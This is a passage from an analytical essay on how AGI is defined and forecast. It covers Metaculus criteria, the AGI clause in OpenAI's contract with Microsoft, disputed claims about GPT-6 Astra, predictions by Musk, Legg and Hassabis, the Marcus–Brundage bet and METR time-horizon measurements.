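A system could pass Anthony's four tests and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation or run a small office for a week, so passing them would not necessarily make it the "human-like AI" of The Decoder's headline. Such a gap seemed less likely in 2020. Language models have since turned out to have very uneven abilities, which makes passing the tests weaker evidence of general ability.

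The tests have also become too strict in other ways. Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after it did research for him, yet in the second half of 2026 the median forecast for the first *weakly* general system was still September 2027. A model that can do research may still fail to qualify because nobody has published a video of it exploring 24 rooms in an Atari game, or because its training data included too many SAT exams.

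The question is still reasonably well posed. People who knew all the facts could disagree about the SAT rule or about which date counts, but a vote of three people would settle the disagreement. Even so, a question with precise criteria can have a single answer that doesn't tell readers what they wanted to know. The Manifold market on weak AGI was meant to stay closer to the ordinary meaning, so it required "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had arrived. One user refused to bet on those terms because they thought such experts were biased.

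There is a good case for keeping the four tests, even though Metaculus could have replaced them with better ones. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high still show whether someone is losing weight. Similarly, the 24-year fall in the median forecast between 2020 and 2023 can't be due to new criteria, because the criteria stayed the same. This makes the fall easier to interpret than the difference between the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, which used different definitions and different experts.

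The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 over the same period, so part of the fall may reflect newcomers who were more optimistic about AI from the start, rather than people changing their minds. Still, a change of 24 years is too large to be explained by uncertainty about how the question will be resolved. The movements since early 2025 have been about a year or less, and doubts about who will run the tests and how strictly Anthony and his experts will read the rules could easily account for changes of that size.

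## OpenAI's use of "AGI": charter, contract, announcement

From 2019 until April 2026, agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed yet, so somebody might have had to name the day it arrived. Much more depended on that decision than on the Metaculus ruling, where forecasters lose some points if Anthony and his experts rule late.

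### The charter's definition

In its charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is about results, so neither Dijkstra's remark about submarines nor Searle's argument about understanding counts against it. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or the best ones, how much help an autonomous system may have, whether physical jobs count, or who would judge.

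Even "most" is ambiguous, because work can be measured by number of workers or by wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical work for $30,000 a year and 40 work in offices for $80,000. A system outperforms all the office workers and none of the others. That is 40% of the work by number of workers, but 64% by wages, because the office workers earn $3.2 million of the $5 million total. If competition from the system then halves office pay, the office workers' share of wages falls to 47%, and the system no longer counts as AGI because it lowered their pay. Using the wages of a fixed year would prevent this.

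Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, similarly told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. OpenAI could reply that it cares about AI's effects on society, and that machines that do people's work will affect their lives whether or not anyone calls the machines intelligent.

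In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which brings back every difficulty Kelly raised.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. To apply that trigger, OpenAI would have to forecast when a rival will meet a definition that comes with no test, and it would have a commercial reason to conclude that the rival was still far away.

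### What the contract used instead

A company can't easily stop paying a partner on a vaguely defined date, though it can pursue a vaguely defined goal for years. One side usually gains if the date comes early and the other if it comes late, and a judge settling their dispute needs a criterion they can check. Insurers specify a wind speed or a depth of rain for the same reason, since a policy that paid out for "bad weather" would cause frequent disputes.

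*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how the two companies handled AGI in their agreements. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Once AGI arrived, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would decide too early. Nick Bostrom joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to end its obligations to Microsoft.

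A 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to a definition based on work, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

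People made fun of the $100 billion profit threshold, and it is absurd as a measure of intelligence, since a system that cured every disease for free would fail while a mediocre one that sold enough advertising might pass. It makes more sense as a contract term, because it prevented OpenAI from cutting off its investors before its systems could earn them their full return. It also meant that AGI, as the contract defined it, was years away regardless of what the models could do, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Whether the threshold had been met could still be a matter of judgment, because the reported wording was about the *ability* to generate the profits, which someone would have had to estimate before the money came in.

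In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

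A panel can produce a single answer, as the vote of three people can for Anthony's question. But that answer would have been the date of the panel's verdict, which could have come long after the system was built, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI chose to declare AGI. In its announcement, Microsoft didn't name the panel's members, give the definition they would use or mention the $100 billion. The 2030 cut-off at least limited how much could depend on the panel.

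From 27 April 2026, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't use the term "AGI". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

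| Agreement | What depended on AGI | How the companies would know it had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights | OpenAI decides |
| 2023, as reported | Microsoft's commercial rights | systems can earn early investors about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | revenue sharing, exclusive rights, access to research methods | OpenAI declares it and a panel agrees |
| April 2026 | nothing that the companies announced | no need to know; payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 |

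The last version is well posed because it depends on the end of 2030, a date both companies can agree on. The contract no longer depends on when AGI arrives, so the companies still don't have to agree on what AGI is.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the amendment. Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard points out that OpenAI didn't formally make the claim in its launch materials.

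Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This definition is easier to meet than the charter's if the charter includes physical work. Astra may not meet even the easier definition, since it completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate on ordinary tasks may well be higher, because test designers pick difficult ones.

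In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had expected AGI to be a point in time that everyone would agree on, but it hadn't turned out like that at all.

Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. He had made a similar point in August 2025, when he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals used different definitions, according to Newsio (2025). Altman and Brockman disagree less than the headlines suggest. Altman also said on the podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and neither man offered a test for it.

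On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", and that Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he said on an earnings call that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks" and that such milestones were now "kind of senseless". Achieving AGI "for many tasks" is an odd idea, because people introduced the word "general" to exclude systems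 that are good at only some tasks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. He objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which lists ten abilities, but now appealed to ten much harder tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He had published both lists before Astra existed, so he didn't write either one to exclude it. But a system could meet one standard years before the other, so Marcus should say which he is using when he denies that AGI has arrived.

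### One model, two scores

The most quoted figure about Astra was its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The charter's definition is about work rather than learning, so a system could do very well by one definition and badly by the other.

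To measure efficiency, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than that median, on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

That comparison comes from a setup in which Astra kept its private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations to save space. ARC Prize calls this setup the provider adapter because it uses features the model's maker designed. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%.

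| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did about equally well however much it reasoned. Without it, more reasoning mostly helped, presumably because the model had to keep re-deriving what it had already understood. The table may also explain a discrepancy that made some people suspicious. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better of two real results.

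The standard setup is fairer for ranking companies' models against one another, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since ARC Prize's human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and Astra falls well short of that. The question "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" doesn't specify whether "AI" means the model alone or the model together with the software around it, and here that choice changes Astra's score by 37 percentage points.

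ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of intelligence. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

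### Astra and the other proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society looked for evidence for Brockman's and Huang's claims. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It therefore compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests.

The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for two of the oldest ideas, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. But newer models don't always do better. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about very long documents.

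Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test of very hard academic questions, when it could use tools. It scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a newer set of research-level mathematics problems. Neither test has an agreed pass mark for AGI, so these scores can't establish whether Astra is AGI.

Another proposal is the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested. A machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so someone would first have to connect Astra to a robot. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people do for pay. This test is the closest to OpenAI's charter, but a proper version would take months. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

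It also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but if AGI has to be a single system, as Anthony's Metaculus question requires, it is not evidence that Astra is AGI.

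### Unclear meaning or vested interests?

Everyone in this dispute was discussing the same model and had access to the same published scores. Perhaps they disagreed because "AGI" has no settled meaning, as Rebecca Johnson thinks. She doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, on the grounds that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly speaking, that is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to answer no.

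Or perhaps the speakers wanted different answers. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and TechSpot made the connection in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus has criticised the industry's approach for decades and would have to admit a large mistake if Huang were right.

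The blog Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI first stopped its payments from depending on any test of AGI and then announced the AGI era. The author is careful not to infer a motive, and the contract gives mixed evidence of one. Until April, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI money by ending its payments to Microsoft. That incentive was gone by September, so the contract can't have been the reason for Brockman's claim. But the amendment also meant that no one had the job of checking such a claim, so Brockman could make it without the risk that Microsoft would contest it or a panel would reject it.

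Interests can't fully explain the disagreement. Altman and Brockman run the same company, yet one dismissed the term "AGI" two days before the other celebrated AGI's arrival. Microsoft and OpenAI also won't seriously dispute whether the year 2030 has ended, however much money depends on it, because people with opposite interests can only keep arguing in good faith if the criterion is open to interpretation.

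Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the charter's definition, because nobody has shown how much paid work Astra does better than people. OpenAI's GDPval tests something close to this, using economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI left it out of the launch announcement and the accompanying safety report. Live Science reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version, Astra ranked well below where GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked. A ranking of models doesn't show how any of them compares with a professional, and even a high GDPval score would cover single tasks, not jobs that last for months. Still, this kind of evidence could support or undermine the charter's version of the claim far more than a score on puzzle games could.

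Investors have a stake in what AI does but little reason to care what it is called. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, it should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Roytburg writes that Huang's announcement doesn't matter to the market. That is a reason to doubt that investors expect explosive growth soon, but it is weak evidence about whether Astra is AGI, since even a system that met the charter's definition might take years to change the economy.

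Bostrom told TRT World that differences between definitions "didn't matter much" while AGI was still far away, but become relevant as it gets closer. In the invented example of abilities A, B and C, the weights made no difference until AI passed human level on one of them. OpenAI could write its charter in 2018 without deciding whether "most work" meant most workers or most wages, because no system came close to either. By September 2026, Astra arguably satisfied some loose definitions and clearly failed some strict ones, so people who had used the term "AGI" for years found out that they meant different things by it.

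Walsh did make a prediction that is more definite than a claim about whether AGI has arrived. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People could test this by giving Astra and an eight-year-old the same tasks, but they would first have to agree with Walsh on what counts as trivial.

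## Predictions by Elon Musk and Shane Legg, and how to restate them

Walsh's prediction compares one named model with an eight-year-old. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has been making a much bigger prediction since 2024, but it is far less clear who or what he is comparing.

Modern Ghana's *AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029* dates the first version to 13 March 2024. Musk wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than "all humans combined". He was replying to a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast, according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). In an interview the next month he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Later versions have later dates:

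| When Musk spoke | Smarter than any one person | Smarter than everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | around the end of 2025 | about 2029 |
| 2025 | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | |
| January 2026 | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| August 2026 | end of 2027, for "anything digital" | |

Musk gave the January 2026 dates on a panel at Davos, which NDTV (2026) reported. That month Fortune (2026) also quoted him as "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says that in August Musk pushed the first date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus twice offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply.

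The August prediction differs from the earlier one in more than its date. It leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires AI to be superhuman at *anything* digital. A system could be smarter than every person overall without meeting that standard.

On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. If Musk meant what he had predicted in August, he was claiming that it had come true 13 months early. Otherwise he was using a different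 standard that he didn't state.

### Was the first prediction wrong?

Marcus says the 2024 prediction didn't come true, and the website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) lists it as "Missed". The LessWrong user jessicata more cautiously calls it "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate.

The first difficulty is that "any single human" is ambiguous. Musk may have meant that no individual would do as well as AI across the full range of tasks, or that AI would beat each person at whatever that person does best, such as law for a lawyer. In 2025 he chose the second meaning by defining digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything".

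By that definition, one counterexample is enough to make the prediction false. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI models reached the gold-medal standard, but none solved the sixth problem, which a few of the teenage contestants did. If Musk meant smarter overall, it is less certain that the prediction failed. The leading models of 2025 could answer questions about more subjects than any person, but they were poor at remembering what had happened the day before. Anyone who calls the prediction wrong has to decide that such weaknesses outweigh the models' breadth.

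Graders who write the rules after a forecast is made can easily grade a different claim. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is good evidence against his advice about training, but he forecast that software would read scans better than radiologists, and hospitals could employ more radiologists even if it did.

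### All humans combined

Musk's other prediction, from the April 2024 interview, was that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans, which suggests adding up computing power. The human total can be estimated. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) puts a child's brain at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion brains would perform about 8 × 10²⁴. Musk said that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, raising or lowering the brain estimate by a factor of a thousand would move the date when AI overtakes humans by only three years.

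This makes the date fairly stable, but it is the date when AI surpasses humanity's total computing power rather than what people can do together. Eight billion people working separately on the same crossword have eight billion times the computing power of one person, but they won't solve it much better than the best solver among them. What people can do together depends on how they divide the work and pass on what they learn.

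An article in The Conversation argues from this that comparing AI with individuals is misleading. It points out that no scientist works alone and that even language is a collective achievement. Groups whose members think differently and communicate well can outperform their most capable member. The article concludes that treating AI and human intelligence as competitors on the same terms is a "category error".

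The premises are largely right, and they give good reason to distrust headlines about AI beating "humans" at an exam, since the human candidates had to work without books or colleagues. But they show only that humanity is a much stronger opponent than one person, not that AI can't surpass it. The article also says that AI systems process information in isolation, which is no longer generally true. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind has described how millions of AI agents might work together as companies and scientific communities do, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of his essay. He expects such groups to lose efficiency through poor coordination and to spread errors among their members, as groups of people do.

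Genewein's standard for superintelligence is that AI consistently outperforms large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. This standard compares a team with a team and could be tested, although the test would be slow and very expensive.

Even unlimited funding wouldn't make it possible to test whether AI surpasses the whole of humanity. People now use AI, so the most that humanity can do includes what it does with AI's help, and AI can't surpass a group that includes it. The test would require a humanity that doesn't use AI, which no longer exists.

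The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it is to separate AI from humanity. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for about 160 years. Alpöge and Claude did it in months, but Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work throughout. They also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that at least hundreds of people had written over several years. Marcus is right that the proof isn't a victory of AI alone over humanity, but humans didn't achieve it alone either. Musk's wording gives no way to divide the credit, and neither does anyone else's.

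### Shane Legg and the year 2028

Shane Legg has kept 2028 as the date in his forecast since late 2011, when he wrote on his blog that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then, according to ITHome's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He repeated the forecast in 2023 and 2024. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it and thought it premature to say AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November, Digg reported that he now gave a provisional 65% chance before 2028.

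Legg has become more specific about the event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes three stages:

- **Minimal AGI** can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do.
- **Full AGI** covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.
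- **Artificial superintelligence** goes beyond that.

It is hard to tell whether Legg's 2011 forecast was about minimal AGI. If he meant something closer to full AGI, he kept the date but made the target easier. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, because it can mean before the year starts or before it ends. The difference hardly mattered in 2011, but at the end of 2026 the first deadline is one year away and the second is two.

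A single outcome also can't prove a 50% forecast wrong. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, while Legg's 65% would score about 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. People can compare these scores over many forecasts to judge whose probabilities to trust. Musk says "probably" and "for sure" instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can score him this way.

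Legg also proposes a test in which a system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people would then get access to every detail of the system and spend months searching for an ordinary task it can't do. If they found none, the system would count as minimal AGI. The test is stricter than "minimal" suggests. As with dominance, the date would depend on the last ordinary task that AI learned to do.

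Google DeepMind researchers published a more detailed scale, the Levels of AGI, in 2023. Level 0 is no AI, and a system at level 1 is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and at level 5 it outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. For example, a chess engine can be at narrow level 5, while the first version of ChatGPT was at general level 1. AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that Legg put the models of that time at level 3, but only for specific tasks.

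The levels make it much clearer which people AI is being compared with. "The 90th percentile of skilled adults" means that a translation program is compared with people who can translate, not with the general public. But the scale doesn't specify the list of tasks, or how many of them a system has to do at a given level to reach that level in general. The top of the scale also compares AI with individuals, so a level 5 system could be better than any individual biologist in the world and still do worse than a large laboratory.

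### The same year for different events

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and founded it with Legg and others, uses "AGI" to mean something harder to achieve. At Davos in January 2026, he said it meant all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". The system would need to produce a theory like Einstein's general relativity and a new style of art like Picasso's, and it would also need physical skill. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts his Davos estimate of five to ten years with his statement a few months later that AGI might come in 2030, plus or minus a year. By October, his estimate was two to three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

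Legg and Hassabis both seem to expect AGI in about 2028, but they may mean different things by it. Hassabis's January definition resembles Legg's *full* AGI, which would follow in the early 2030s by Legg's figures. If Hassabis still uses that definition, their predictions differ by several years. If he has relaxed it, they may agree, and part of the change in his date since January comes from the definition.

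The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil gives separate forecasts for separate events. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation, which also requires machines to do every job, was 2040. These forecasts are consistent because they give different probabilities for different events, but a journalist could quote either as "when Erdil expects AI to surpass us".

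### Three versions of Musk's prediction

Musk could have made his first prediction precise from the beginning. The three questions below are possible versions of it, and they share these terms. The system is one model that anyone could buy on 31 December 2025, with the tools its maker sold alongside it, and the same model has to do every task. An independent organisation tests the unchanged model by 30 June 2026. Musk and Marcus each choose one panel member, those two members choose a third, and the panel settles disputes by majority vote. A question is void if nobody runs its test by the deadline.

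| | Best all-rounder | Best specialist | A week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 adults, 200 of them winners of academic or quiz contests | five leading specialists in each of 20 fields | five experienced professionals in each of 20 occupations |
| Tasks | 100 new questions, five per field, ten minutes each | ten new problems per field, up to a day each | one new computer-based project per occupation, about 40 hours each |
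| Margin and reliability | average of five attempts beats the highest human total | average of five attempts beats the best specialist in every field | first attempt beats the median professional in at least 16 occupations |
| Marking | answer key written beforehand | three other specialists, who don't know whose work they are marking | three clients, who don't know either |
| Cost limit | $10 per question | $1,000 per problem | a professional's pay for the week |

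The answers to these questions can easily differ for the same model. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 in every field, the best all-rounder averages 65, and the best specialist in each field scores 90. The model passes the first test and fails the second in all 20 fields. The question about a week's work is separate from both. A model might beat every specialist at problems that take a day and still fail at a project that takes five, or it might do better work than the median professional in most occupations without matching the best specialist in any.

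No one ran these tests, but some evidence suggests how they would have gone. The answer to the first question would probably have been yes, because hardly anyone can answer hard questions in twenty fields. The answer to the second would almost certainly have been no, given the olympiad problem that the models had failed a few months earlier. The answer to the third would probably have been no too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026, the company's coding agents succeeded on their own at only 13% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and the projects in the third question are at least five times as long. If so, Musk would have been right about one version of his prediction and wrong about the other two.

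The rule about missing tests matters because people may not run a test even when AI could pass it. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a birthday party for about 20 children and adults, including invitations, food, decorations and a piñata. By August it seemed as if AI ought to manage this, but nobody had documented a case, and setting it up might have cost more than anyone wanted to spend on a child's party. If a missing test counts as "no", forecasters also have to predict whether anyone will run the test, as they did for the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. Voiding the question avoids this, but then nobody learns who was right.

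A judge also needs rules that cover the case that arises. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president now says the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that it hasn't decided whether to pay, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

### A list of tasks

Marcus did find someone to bet with, Miles Brundage. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on the ten tasks that Marcus would later cite against Huang. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the full list and the terms of the bet. Marcus and Brundage would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing sound legal briefs and writing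 more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Both will donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The judges may accept that AI can do a task even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

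A list like this is easy to understand, and a reader can picture each item. But setting the pass mark at eight means AI must do at least two of the four hardest tasks, because only six are in the two easier groups. Few people could do even one of those four. The bet is therefore closer to a question about when AI will match exceptional people than about when it will match typical ones, although Marcus and Brundage both describe success as strong evidence of generality.

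Judges could also disagree about what counts as "engaging" or "Pulitzer-caliber". In September 2026 Marcus thought AI had solved approximately none of the ten. At least one reader of jessicata's list had argued months earlier that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably handle the programming task.

Narrower bets can be settled with less argument. In 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI could produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the deadline. He could concede because he had said in advance what would change his mind, but the bet gained this clarity by covering only number theory.

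### Task length in human time

A list has one pass mark, and once AI reaches it the list has nothing more to measure. METR instead measures how long a task AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

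P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* shows how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The model didn't necessarily work for that long. It succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long.

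METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an early 2026 update, estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, which means doubling in less than four months. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon would have to double nearly nine times to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. That would happen in the autumn of 2028 if it doubled every four months, or at the end of 2030 if it doubled every seven.

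Such extrapolations assume that each doubling is a comparable step, which may be false. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

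The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do inside a company. OpenAI's figures partly support this. By October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real work was probably at or below about three hours. That is shorter than the horizon METR had measured for Opus 4.5 almost a year before. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

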